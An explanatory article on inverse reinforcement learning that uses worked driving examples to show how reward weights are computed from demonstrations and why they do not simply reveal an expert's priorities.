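# What rewards inferred from demonstrations reveal about an expert's priorities

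## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer a reward function from recordings of someone doing a task. A reward function is a rule that scores situations and actions, and IRL looks for one that gives the recorded behaviour a high score. Engineers use the inferred rewards to train robots and self-driving cars, while economists and cognitive scientists use them to describe what people want.

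A driver coming down a slip road slows before merging onto a motorway. The driver might slow out of care for safety, dislike of jolts (slowing early avoids hard braking later), courtesy to a lorry in the near lane, or habit. A camera above the road would record the same few seconds in all four cases, yet people often take the reward that IRL infers from such recordings to show which explanation is correct.

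### One merge in the terms of the field

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the car's speed and position and the gap to the next vehicle. An action is something the driver can do in that state, such as brake or hold speed. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If a driver brakes seven times out of ten in a given state, their policy gives braking a probability of 0.7 in that state. Researchers call the person they record the expert, regardless of how well that person drives, and call each recorded sequence of states and actions a demonstration.

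The reward function assigns a number to each state and action. The model assumes that the driver seeks a high total over time, which matters because braking costs time now and may pay off only three seconds later. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later rewards count: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. The value of a policy π is the total that it earns on average:

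V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities with which each action leads to each next state form a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy of high value under a given reward, whereas IRL infers the reward from given behaviour.

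A car can be in far too many states for anyone to score them one by one, so much of the work on IRL builds the reward out of features, which are measured properties such as the gap to the next car. In the simplest and most readable form, the reward is a weighted sum:

r(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₖfₖ(s, a)

Each f is a feature and each w is its weight. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as a case where this helps. It is hard to specify exactly how a driver should trade one aim against another, but a researcher can list the features that might matter and infer only their weights from the data.

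Suppose the list for the merge has three entries, and that the two ways of merging compare like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Seconds taken | Seconds too close to another car | Jolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Slow early | 13 | 1 | 2 |

All three are things to avoid, so it is easier to treat them as penalties, or negative rewards, with each weight being the penalty for one unit. If the penalty is 1 for each second, 2 for each second too close and 0 for a jolt, then the total is 10 + 8 = 18 for holding speed and 13 + 2 = 15 for slowing, so a driver with these weights slows.

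The totals in the table are feature counts. A feature count is the amount of a feature that builds up over a trajectory (discounted if γ is below 1), averaged over demonstrations when there are several. With a linear reward, a policy's value is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by its weight, because the weights are constants and can be factored out of the average.

### The inverse problem, posed twice

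The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 as one of using measurements of an agent's behaviour, sensory inputs and physical environment to determine the reward it is optimising. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its usual mathematical form, extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. This form makes the strong assumption that the expert behaves optimally. They considered the case where the researcher knows the expert's whole policy and the more realistic case where the researcher has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. They also found that a large set of rewards, including a reward of zero everywhere, makes the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty that has occupied the field ever since.

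Econometricians had already developed a similar method from models of choice. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices. The resulting field, dynamic discrete choice, also infers the rewards that would explain people's behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields and show that they have arrived at nearly the same equations.

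Economics and machine learning differ mostly in how they use the inferred reward. Economists want to predict what people will do under conditions that have no close precedent, and whether they will be better off. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of Danish car owners. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. The study therefore inferred consumers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the high tax, then computed what those preferences would lead to under other tax rates. Machine learning researchers have mostly wanted an agent that can do the task.

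### Copying the actions instead

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to get an agent that does the job, and it needs no reward or other description of what the expert was trying to achieve. It treats the action that the expert took in each recorded state as the right answer for that state. The engineer chooses a form for the policy, often a neural network, and a measure of how far the policy's actions are from the expert's, then adjusts the policy until that measure is small.

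*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a cloned policy makes small errors that carry the car into states the expert seldom or never visited. There the policy has little to copy, so its errors grow. This mismatch between training and use is called covariate shift. In the book's example, a robot has to cross a city quickly. A clone may learn to turn right at one junction and then fail at another that the expert never reached. With IRL, the robot could instead learn that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and apply that to streets outside the recordings.

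A reward can also apply to a machine that handles differently from the expert's. A loaded van needs longer to stop than the expert's car, so if it braked when the expert did, it would brake too late. Planning the van's braking with the same penalties for time, closeness and jolts makes it brake earlier.

These advantages depend on having found the right reward. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) rightly list as a "presupposition" the idea that a reward is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is inferred from city traffic. If the inference confuses the driver's preferences with the way city traffic moves, the car may do well in town but badly on country roads, the kind of failure people turned to IRL to avoid.

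Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, say plain imitation is about "how" an expert solves a task and IRL is about "why". That fairly describes IRL's aim, but its output is a set of numbers under which the expert's behaviour scores well. Explaining why the expert behaved that way takes further argument.

### Producing behaviour and describing the expert

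Researchers have had two purposes for IRL from the start. Ng and Russell named both: helping a machine acquire skilled behaviour, and finding the reward that a natural system, such as a foraging bee, is optimising. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) likewise distinguishes between learning a policy from an expert and learning the reward for its own sake. The two purposes share most of their methods but have different standards of success, and an error that does no harm to an engineer can leave a psychologist with a false result.

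The algebra of feature counts explains why. Suppose a robot car's feature counts differ from the expert's by at most a small amount ε, taking the distance between the two lists of numbers. Value is weights times feature counts, so the gap in value is the weights times the difference in counts:

|V(robot) − V(expert)| = |w · (μ_robot − μ_expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ε ≤ ε

Here μ stands for the feature counts, and the last step assumes only that someone has scaled the weights so that their length ‖w‖ is at most 1. The bound holds for every such set of weights at once, the driver's true ones included, so the engineer never needs to know which ones those are. Abbeel and Ng say as much about their own algorithm: it may never recover the expert's reward, and its policy will still perform close to the expert by the standard of that unknown reward. (This holds if the true reward really is a weighted sum of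 the listed features.)

The options in the table can also be scored with different weights. The penalty for a second is still 1, but the penalty for a jolt is now 1 and there is none for closeness. Holding speed then has a total penalty of 10 + 6 = 16 and slowing has 13 + 2 = 15, so this driver also slows. An engineer who wants a car that merges like the expert on this slip road can use either reward. The choice matters to someone who wants to know whether the driver minds being close to other cars, because the earlier reward penalises closeness twice as much as lost time and this one doesn't penalise it at all.

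The engineer can safely use either set of weights only while the road stays the same. On a longer slip road, where holding speed and slowing each cause 2 jolts, the weights on closeness still favour slowing, by 15 to 18, but the weights on jolts now favour holding speed, by 12 to 15, so a car using them spends four seconds too close to its neighbour.

*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies how to choose a reward when a whole set of rewards is equally compatible with the data. It shows that the best choice depends on the application and need not come from that set. This is sensible advice for training a machine when the only aim is good behaviour. It would be a perverse way to describe a person, because it can mean reporting a reward that the evidence does not support.

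The two purposes are easy to confuse in practice. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which Google Maps researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. This improvement shows that the method succeeded at producing behaviour. Rawat and Rust also write that the trip data "revealed travelers' route preferences", with trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The data may well have revealed these preferences, but better routes are not enough to establish that.

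### Three claims about an inferred reward

The vocabulary of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes it easy to confuse three separate claims about an inferred reward: that it predicts what the expert does, that it identifies the expert's reasons, and that it captures what the expert values. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define IRL as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour, which makes no claim about the agent's mind. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write of motivations, Gammelli and colleagues of the expert's intent, and Rawat and Rust of preferences.

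Prediction is the easiest to test, but a reward can pass the test without containing any insight. Rawat and Rust give the extreme case. If the driver slows on 70 per cent of approaches, the reward for slowing can be set to the logarithm of 0.7, about −0.36, and the reward for holding speed to the logarithm of 0.3, about −1.20. In the usual model of noisy choice, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value. The exponentials of these two rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. If the rewards in every other state are set the same way, every state has a value of zero, so the future doesn't affect the choice. The reward then fits the driver's behaviour perfectly, but only because it restates the driver's record in logarithms. A harder test is prediction after something has changed. Some models pass this test. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model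 fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour.

If an inferred reward describes a driver's reasons, then the features with large weights are the considerations the driver was responding to. This implies something about how the driver would behave in conditions that were not recorded. A driver who slows because the car ahead is close should not slow when the motorway is empty, but a driver who slows on that stretch from habit still will. If all the data came from rush hour, a large weight on closeness would predict both drivers equally well, even though closeness is only the first driver's reason for slowing.

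Identifying what someone values is a further step beyond predicting their behaviour and identifying their reasons. Consider a delivery driver whose employer logs every hard stop and docks pay for it. The driver slows early to avoid jolts, and would do so on any road where the logger was running, so a large weight on jolts correctly predicts the driver's behaviour and captures the reason for it. But the driver cares about the pay, not about a smooth ride. Inferred weights can also understate what someone values. Someone who puts safety above everything may follow too closely at the end of a long shift, and the weights inferred from that hour will put only a small penalty on closeness.

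## How weights on features are computed from demonstrations

The weights that people read as an expert's priorities have different meanings depending on how they are computed. One early method uses the weights to train a policy, and nobody needs their values afterwards. Later methods estimate the weights directly by finding the values that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

### Matching the expert's feature counts

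A policy whose feature counts lie within ε of the expert's also has a value within ε of the expert's, under every linear reward whose weights have length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng built an algorithm on that inequality. It first estimates the expert's counts from m demonstrations:

μ_expert ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ f(sᵢₜ)

Here sᵢₜ is the state at step t of demonstration i, and f lists the features of that state. The algorithm then builds up a collection of policies:

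1. Pick any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2 searches for a reward on which the expert outperforms every policy in the collection by more than ε, and step 4 trains a policy to do well on that reward. If step 2 finds no such reward, then for any weights, including the expert's own, some policy in the collection performs within ε of the expert.

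That policy may differ depending on the weights, so a last stage mixes the policies. Suppose the expert on the slip road slows early on two merges out of three. By the earlier figures for the two ways of merging, the expert averages 12 seconds per merge, with 2 seconds too close to another car and 3.3 jolts. A robot that rolls a die before each merge, and slows if it lands on 1 to 4, has the same averages and therefore the same total penalty, whatever the weights. This is true whatever the expert's reasons for slowing on some merges and holding speed on others.

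A simpler version of the algorithm makes it easier to see what the weights are. In each round it sets

w = μ_expert − μ_robot

where μ_robot is the closest that a mixture of the robot's policies has so far come to the expert's counts. A feature gets a large positive weight because the robot's driving still contains too little of it. As the imitation improves the gap shrinks, and the final weights describe only the small errors that remain.

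Abbeel and Ng also derived a formula for how many demonstrations are enough even in the worst case. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerated error of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95 per cent confidence, it gives about 2,900. In their own driving experiment, they used one demonstration per style.

### Five driving styles and their weights

The experiment simulated a motorway on which the car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so the driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all, then preferred the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. In two more styles, the driver kept to the right-hand side of the road, leaving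 the lane to avoid cars in one and returning to it to hit them in the other. In the fifth, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic.

The reward had 15 features: five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds the researchers looked through the resulting policies and picked one for each style. These are some of the weights behind the policies they picked:

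| Style | Demonstrator's time in collision | Weight on collision | Weight on left lane | Weight on middle lane | Weight on right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | −0.106 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 0.108 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

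The nasty right-lane driver and the middle-lane driver spent the same share of their time in collision, but the first was aiming at the cars and the second was ignoring them. The weights capture this difference, and the weight on collision is more than eleven times as large for the first driver. They can do this because they depend on the alternatives available to the driver as well as on the counts. Anyone who stays in the middle lane at that speed will run into cars there, so the second driver's lane and speed are enough to explain the collisions.

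Other weights have no basis in the driving styles. The middle-lane driver had no reason to prefer the left lane to the right, yet the penalty on the right lane is nearly twice the penalty on the left. The nice driver ranked the middle lane above the left, but the weights on those two lanes are almost identical. Abbeel and Ng write that the weights "generally make intuitive sense" but that their theory doesn't guarantee anything about them. They also knew what each driver had been trying to do, which makes it much easier to make sense of the weights.

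### Choosing one model among those that match

Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can have the same feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them with a principle from statistical physics. They took the probability distribution over trajectories that reproduces the expert's average counts and has the highest entropy, which means it spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without justification from the counts.

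In a world where each action has a certain outcome, this distribution always has the same form:

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

Here τ is a trajectory, f(τ) is the list of its feature totals, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Dividing by Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

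The weights in this derivation are Lagrange multipliers, numbers that enforce the constraints in an optimisation. Each weight takes the value that makes the model's average for its feature equal to the expert's. It can be read as the strength of the expert's preference only if the expert really chooses in the noisy way the model assumes, which they may not.

To compute the weights, one looks for the values that make the m demonstrations most probable. The logarithm of their joint probability is

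log L(w) = Σᵢ [ w · f(τᵢ) − log Z(w) ] = m [ w · μ_expert − log Z(w) ]

where μ_expert is now the plain average of the feature totals. The slope of this function tells the researcher which way to move the weights. The slope of the first term is μ_expert. The slope of log Z(w) is the average of f(τ) under the model's own probabilities, because each trajectory contributes to Z in proportion to its probability. Dividing by m leaves

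slope = μ_expert − μ_model(w)

The search raises a feature's weight when the expert's trajectories contain more of that feature than the model's do, and lowers it when they contain less. It stops when the feature counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal performance also applies to the fitted model. The function being maximized has no local maxima below the global maximum, so the search reaches the same weights wherever it starts, provided the features are distinct enough to determine them.

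### A driver with three manoeuvres

A small invented case shows the whole calculation. A driver repeatedly faces the same situation and chooses among three manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Jerk | Delay | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 38.4% |
| B | 3 | 1 | 23.3% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 38.4% |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Let j be the penalty for a unit of jerk and d the penalty for a unit of delay, so that the total penalty is j + 4d for manoeuvre A, 3j + d for B and 2j + 2d for C. The probability of each manoeuvre is proportional to exp(−total penalty).

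Dividing one share by another removes Z, and taking the logarithm leaves a difference in cost. For A and B, the logarithm of 38.4/23.3 is 0.5, so B costs 0.5 more than A:

(3j + d) − (j + 4d) = 2j − 3d = 0.5

A and C have equal shares and therefore equal costs:

(2j + 2d) − (j + 4d) = j − 2d = 0

The second equation makes j twice d. Putting that into the first gives d = 0.5 and j = 1. On this model, the driver would accept two units of delay to avoid one unit of jerk.

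With thousands of possible trajectories nobody can solve for the weights by hand like this, and a computer follows the slope instead. Three points show how the counts behave on the way:

| Cost of jerk | Cost of delay | Model's shares of A, B, C | Average jerk | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.42 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 38%, 23%, 38% | 1.85 | 2.53 |

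The last row matches the driver. According to this fit, the driver dislikes delay, even though the driver's average delay, 2.53, is higher than the 2.33 of someone choosing at random. A driver who disliked jerk this much and was indifferent to delay would choose A two times out of three and average 3.24. The actual driver's average is well below that, and the model can account for the difference only if the driver also dislikes delay. Each weight therefore depends on all the others and on which other features are in the list. Leaving out a feature that the driver responds to can change both weights.

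### Different drivers with the same counts

The demonstrations enter the formula for log L(w) only through the average μ_expert. In a linear fit, two sets of recordings with the same average feature counts therefore give the same weights, however different the driving was.

Add a fourth manoeuvre, D, with jerk 2 and delay 2.5, exactly halfway between A and B. One driver never uses D and another never uses B:

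| | A | B | C | D | Average jerk | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who never uses D | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Driver who never uses B | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Model fitted to either | 31% | 11% | 40% | 18% | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The method assigns both drivers a penalty of 2.87 for jerk and 1.56 for delay. It also predicts the same shares of choices for both, which match neither driver's actual shares. The driver who never uses B may have a firm rule against violent manoeuvres, but the averages don't show it. They also omit the order of the choices, so a driver who takes A all morning and C all afternoon looks the same as one who alternates.

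*Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the expert's feature count as a summary of the behaviour that implicitly reveals the expert's preferences. It is certainly a summary, and for this model a complete one. Whether it reveals preferences depends on whether the expert's preferences really do take the form of a fixed price per unit of each listed feature. A researcher can check part of this by comparing the fitted shares with the observed ones, as in the table, where the mismatch is plain. Matching averages are no evidence, because the fit produces them by design. (Rewards built from neural networks can use more detail from the recordings.)

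### From manoeuvres to taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues first applied their method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS positions they recorded for 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments. They described each route with 22 features, which gave the miles on each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn.

A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm computes μ_model in two sweeps. A backward sweep starts at the destination and adds up exp(reward) over all the ways of finishing the trip from each segment. Those totals give the probability of each turn at each junction. A forward sweep then starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of times a route uses each segment, which gives the model's expected feature counts. To save time, the researchers compared each recorded trip only with a fixed class of reasonably good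 routes.

They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of the distance with the driver's actual route, against 72.4 per cent for a model that picks the fastest route. Rawat and Rust describe this as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths, which overstates the result. The model's route matched at least nine tenths of the actual one on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent for the fastest route.

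To make the weights readable, the researchers converted them to seconds, using motorway driving at 65 miles per hour as the standard. Each kind of turn and each mile of each kind of road then had a penalty in seconds. The model also added 1.4 seconds for every segment, whatever its length, which helped it avoid routes made up of many short roads. This penalty is hard to interpret as a dislike of segments themselves, but it improves the fit by standing in for whatever does put taxi drivers off such routes.

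The road network is a convenient case because each turn has a certain outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 method uses an approximation that scores an action by the average of exp(reward) over its outcomes. Rawat and Rust explain that this makes the modelled expert too fond of risk. For example, a gamble with equal chances of a reward of 0 or 4 has an average reward of 2. But the average of exp(0) and exp(4) is about 27.8, which is exp(3.3), so the gamble scores the same as a certain reward of 3.3. In 2010, Ziebart and two of the same colleagues corrected this with a version that counts the randomness in the expert's choices but not the randomness in their outcomes.

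### Alternatives that the researcher supplies

A car on an open road can follow a continuous range of paths and speeds, so an algorithm cannot enumerate every trajectory. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) replaced the sum over all trajectories with a sum over a sample. They used data from real drives through roundabouts, and their features included the average squared jerk, the average squared difference from the speed limit, and a term that grows as another car gets closer. For each recorded drive, a planner generated other drives with the same start and goal. The slope used to adjust the feature weights was the recorded drive's feature counts minus the average counts of the generated drives, with drives that the current reward favoured counting more in the average.

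The weights depend on which alternatives the demonstrations are compared with. Wu and colleagues generated only collision-free paths, partly to make the search smaller. Their fit therefore compares how people drove with other ways of driving safely. It can measure how much extra room drivers like to leave, but not how strongly they avoid crashing.

The fit also averages over people. Wu and colleagues note that they did not model differences between drivers, so their reward is an average over all the demonstrations. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) still uses their model as a reference and learns a single reward from 819 vehicles. If half of those drivers were cautious and half were in a hurry, that reward might not describe any of them.

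*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) uses a calculation very close to the three-manoeuvre example. Ten pairs of people drove powered chairs around an office corridor while talking, for 409 minutes in all. At each of 900 sampled instants, software generated a set of possible movements for the next three seconds. The movement closest to what the driver did counted as the driver's choice, and the probability of choosing each movement was proportional to exp(−cost).

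These weights depend on several decisions Morales and Ferreri made before fitting, as well as on the drivers' preferences. They divided each feature by a typical scale, so that a weight of 1 means about the same influence for every feature. They required every weight to be zero or more, so the fit could not show that someone enjoys hard acceleration. They also took a quarter of the instants from slow driving, although the drivers were nearly always at cruising speed, because a fit without slow driving would not have penalized standing still. That correction is sensible for a machine that has to start from rest, but it means the feature counts are averages over the moments the researchers selected rather than over the driving as it happened.

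### A probability for every reward

A single set of weights can look more certain than the data justify. Suppose someone watches the three-manoeuvre driver only ten times and sees A four times, B twice and C four times. The log ratios give penalty weights of 1.39 for jerk and 0.69 for delay. If just one of the Cs had been a B, both weights would have been −0.29, as though the driver enjoyed jolts and delays. Under Morales and Ferreri's rule against negative weights, the weights would have been 0.15 for jerk and 0 for delay.

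Ramachandran and Amir argued that a typical IRL problem holds too little information for one answer, and proposed to compute a probability for every possible reward. Bayes' theorem gives it:

P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | reward) × P(reward)

Bayes' theorem combines a prior and a likelihood to give the posterior, the probability of each reward given the demonstrations. The prior is the probability that the researcher gives each reward before seeing any data. The likelihood is the probability of the demonstrations under each reward, and it comes from a model of noisy choice. It has to score only the expert's choices because, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the theorem and cancel.

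Suppose there are only two candidates, each with a prior probability of one half. One is the driver from the example, with costs of 1 and 0.5, and the other is a driver who has no preferences and picks at random. After the ten choices of four, two and four, the probability of the driver with preferences is only 60 per cent. After a thousand choices in the original shares, the odds in favour of that driver are over thirty billion to one. The prior matters most when data are scarce. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that the driver had no preferences would give the driver with preferences a probability of only 14 per cent after the same ten choices.

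Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing a prior that suits the problem. If most states probably don't matter, the prior can concentrate rewards near zero. If the task is to reach a goal, the prior can favor a few high rewards and many low ones. Methods without an explicit prior may still have an implicit one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under a particular prior that concentrates rewards near zero.

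With more than a handful of candidate rewards, nobody can compute the posterior directly, so a program draws samples from it. Ramachandran and Amir's program, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward and repeatedly proposes a small change. It accepts each change with a probability that depends on the posterior probabilities of the old and new rewards, and over many steps it visits each reward roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Every proposal requires the best policy for the new reward. Finding that policy from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the program keeps the current policy and updates it only when it is no longer the best. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a successor, ValueWalk.

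Bayesian IRL infers a probability distribution over reward functions, while maximum entropy IRL uses a distribution over trajectories and returns one set of weights. The two methods are easy to confuse because both involve probability distributions. Gammelli and colleagues introduce maximum entropy IRL as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but the equations that follow describe a distribution over trajectories.

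The two methods also model choice differently when a task has several steps. Ramachandran and Amir make the probability of each action proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the total reward the expert would collect by taking that action and then acting perfectly, and α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their own model gives each route a third of the probability. The action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, giving the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each. If a driver actually used all three equally often, that model would have to assign a higher reward to the two routes with the shared stretch. It also predicted the Pittsburgh trips slightly less well. Its predicted routes shared 77.3 per cent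 of their distance with the actual routes, compared with 78.8 per cent for Ziebart and colleagues' model.

A researcher who wants a single reward still has to take it from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the average, and prove that the best policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss. That is reason enough to use the average when training a robot. But the average can mislead as a description of a person, because the posterior often has several separate peaks. Suppose the evidence equally supports a driver who minds only jolts and one who minds only closeness to other cars. The average reward then describes a driver who minds each half as much, and the demonstrations may give almost no support to that description.

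## What a weight on safety or smoothness measures

The fit to the three-manoeuvre driver gave a penalty of 1 for a unit of jerk and 0.5 for a unit of delay. This supports only the conclusion that the driver would accept two more units of delay to avoid one unit of jerk. It doesn't show that smoothness matters twice as much to the driver as speed, because the weights describe a trade-off between units and don't rank the two by importance. Similarly, saffron costs far more per gram than bread, but that doesn't mean people care more about saffron.

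### Units and scales

Suppose the researcher measures jerk in units a quarter of the size. Manoeuvre A then has a jerk of 4 instead of 1, B has 12 and C has 8. The driver hasn't changed, and the model predicts the same shares as before, but the penalty for a unit of jerk falls from 1 to 0.25, which takes it from twice the penalty for a unit of delay to half.

Researchers often try to make weights comparable by dividing each feature by a typical or maximum value. That only replaces one unit with another. Here are four ways of writing down the same driver's preferences:

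| How the researcher measures the features | Penalty for jerk | Penalty for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jerk in quarter-size units | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Each feature divided by its largest value | 3 | 2 |
| The same, with one longer delay in the data | 3 | 5 |

The last row adds a hypothetical recording in which traffic delayed the driver by 10 units. That single recording makes delay look more important than jerk, although the driver would still accept two of the original units of delay to avoid one of jerk.

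In the powered-chair study, Morales and Ferreri divided acceleration by 0.2 metres per second squared, and their planner's weight on the result is 1.05. If they had divided by 0.4, the same preference would have had a weight of 2.1.

A more direct measure of a feature's influence is how much it changes the total penalty across the available options. Among the three manoeuvres, jerk varies by 2 units, which changes the penalty by 2, and delay varies by 3 units, which changes it by 1.5. But this measure depends on the situation as much as on the driver. On a road where the options differed by 10 units of delay, delay would determine most of the same driver's choices, even with the same weights.

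### Strong preferences and consistent choices

The model of noisy choice can include a number for the driver's reliability, which Ramachandran and Amir call α. Here it is the choice sharpness β, which the three-manoeuvre calculation set to 1. In general, the probability of each manoeuvre is proportional to exp(−β × total penalty). At β = 0 the driver picks at random, and at a very high β the driver almost always picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total penalty.

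Because β multiplies every penalty, the shares depend only on the products β × j and β × d. A driver with penalties of 1 and 0.5 and a sharpness of 1 makes the same choices as a driver with penalties of 2 and 1 and a sharpness of 0.5, so no number of recordings could distinguish them. Fixing β at 1 puts all the sharpness into the weights, which is why Morales and Ferreri write that in their fit "larger weights describe a more deterministic driver".

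This matters when comparing people. Suppose the fit to another driver gives penalties of 2 for jerk and 1 for delay. This driver chooses A and C 42 per cent of the time each and B only 16 per cent. The driver may care twice as much as the first about both comfort and time, or may care the same amount and choose more carefully. Either way, both drivers would accept up to two units of delay to avoid one of jerk, and that ratio doesn't depend on β.

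### Features that are the same for every option

Suppose all three manoeuvres cross the same rough patch of road, which adds 5 units of noise to each, and the driver's penalty for a unit of noise is n. Every total penalty rises by 5n, which multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of each manoeuvre's probability by exp(−5n). This factor cancels, so any value of n fits the data equally well.

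The same goes for collisions. If none of the three manoeuvres risks a crash, the penalty for crashing is multiplied by zero in all three totals, so a driver who doesn't mind crashing and one who would do anything to avoid it produce the same recordings. In ordinary driving, all the options a driver seriously considers are usually safe.

The software reports a weight even when the data contain no evidence about it. Many fits include regularisation, a small extra penalty on large weights. Without evidence, regularisation alone sets the weight and pushes it to zero. A driver who is indifferent to crashing would also get a weight of zero, so a reader can tell the two cases apart only if the researcher also reports how much the feature varied among the options.

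### Turning priorities into features

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred separate weights for each of 100 drivers on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. They expressed four priorities as features:

| Priority | Features |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Speed |
| Comfort | Forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, forward jerk |
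| Risk | Closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, collision |
| Interaction | How hard other vehicles would have to brake because of the driver's move |

To measure closeness to the car in front, the researchers chose exp(−h), where h is the headway, the number of seconds the driver would take to reach that car's present position. Increasing the headway from 1 second to 2 lowers this feature by 0.23, but going from 3 seconds to 4 lowers it by only 0.03. Because of this formula, the extra second at close range changes the reward 7.4 times as much as the extra second further back, whatever weight a driver has.

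The comfort weights can show whether a driver avoided changes of speed and lane that need a lot of acceleration or jerk, but not how smoothly the driver carried out the changes. To fit the weights, Huang and colleagues compared each recorded drive with about 30 smooth candidate paths. The recordings were full of small irregular movements, so to make the jerk comparable, they replaced each recorded drive with a smooth curve that had the same start and end, which removed those movements.

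Huang and colleagues fixed the weight on collision at −10 because that gave a more accurate model than learning it. The fixed weight keeps the model away from crashes, but it is not evidence of how much these drivers minded them. A learned weight would not have been much better evidence. Some of the candidate paths ended in a simulated crash, and if none of the recorded drives did, a larger penalty for crashing always fits slightly better, so the learned penalty would grow until regularisation stopped it.

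Huang and colleagues divided each feature by its largest value in the data set, then treated the features with the largest weights as each driver's main concerns. Most drivers had large weights on the distance to the vehicles in front and behind, while the weights on speed, comfort and interaction varied. One driver had a larger weight on speed than on comfort, and a large weight on not making others brake. The model gave this driver a nearly 75 per cent probability of overtaking on the right, which the driver did. It gave another driver, whose largest weights were on comfort, an 88 per cent probability of staying in lane, although the lane to the left was faster. Using different units for the features would not change these predictions, but it might change the order of the drivers' concerns.

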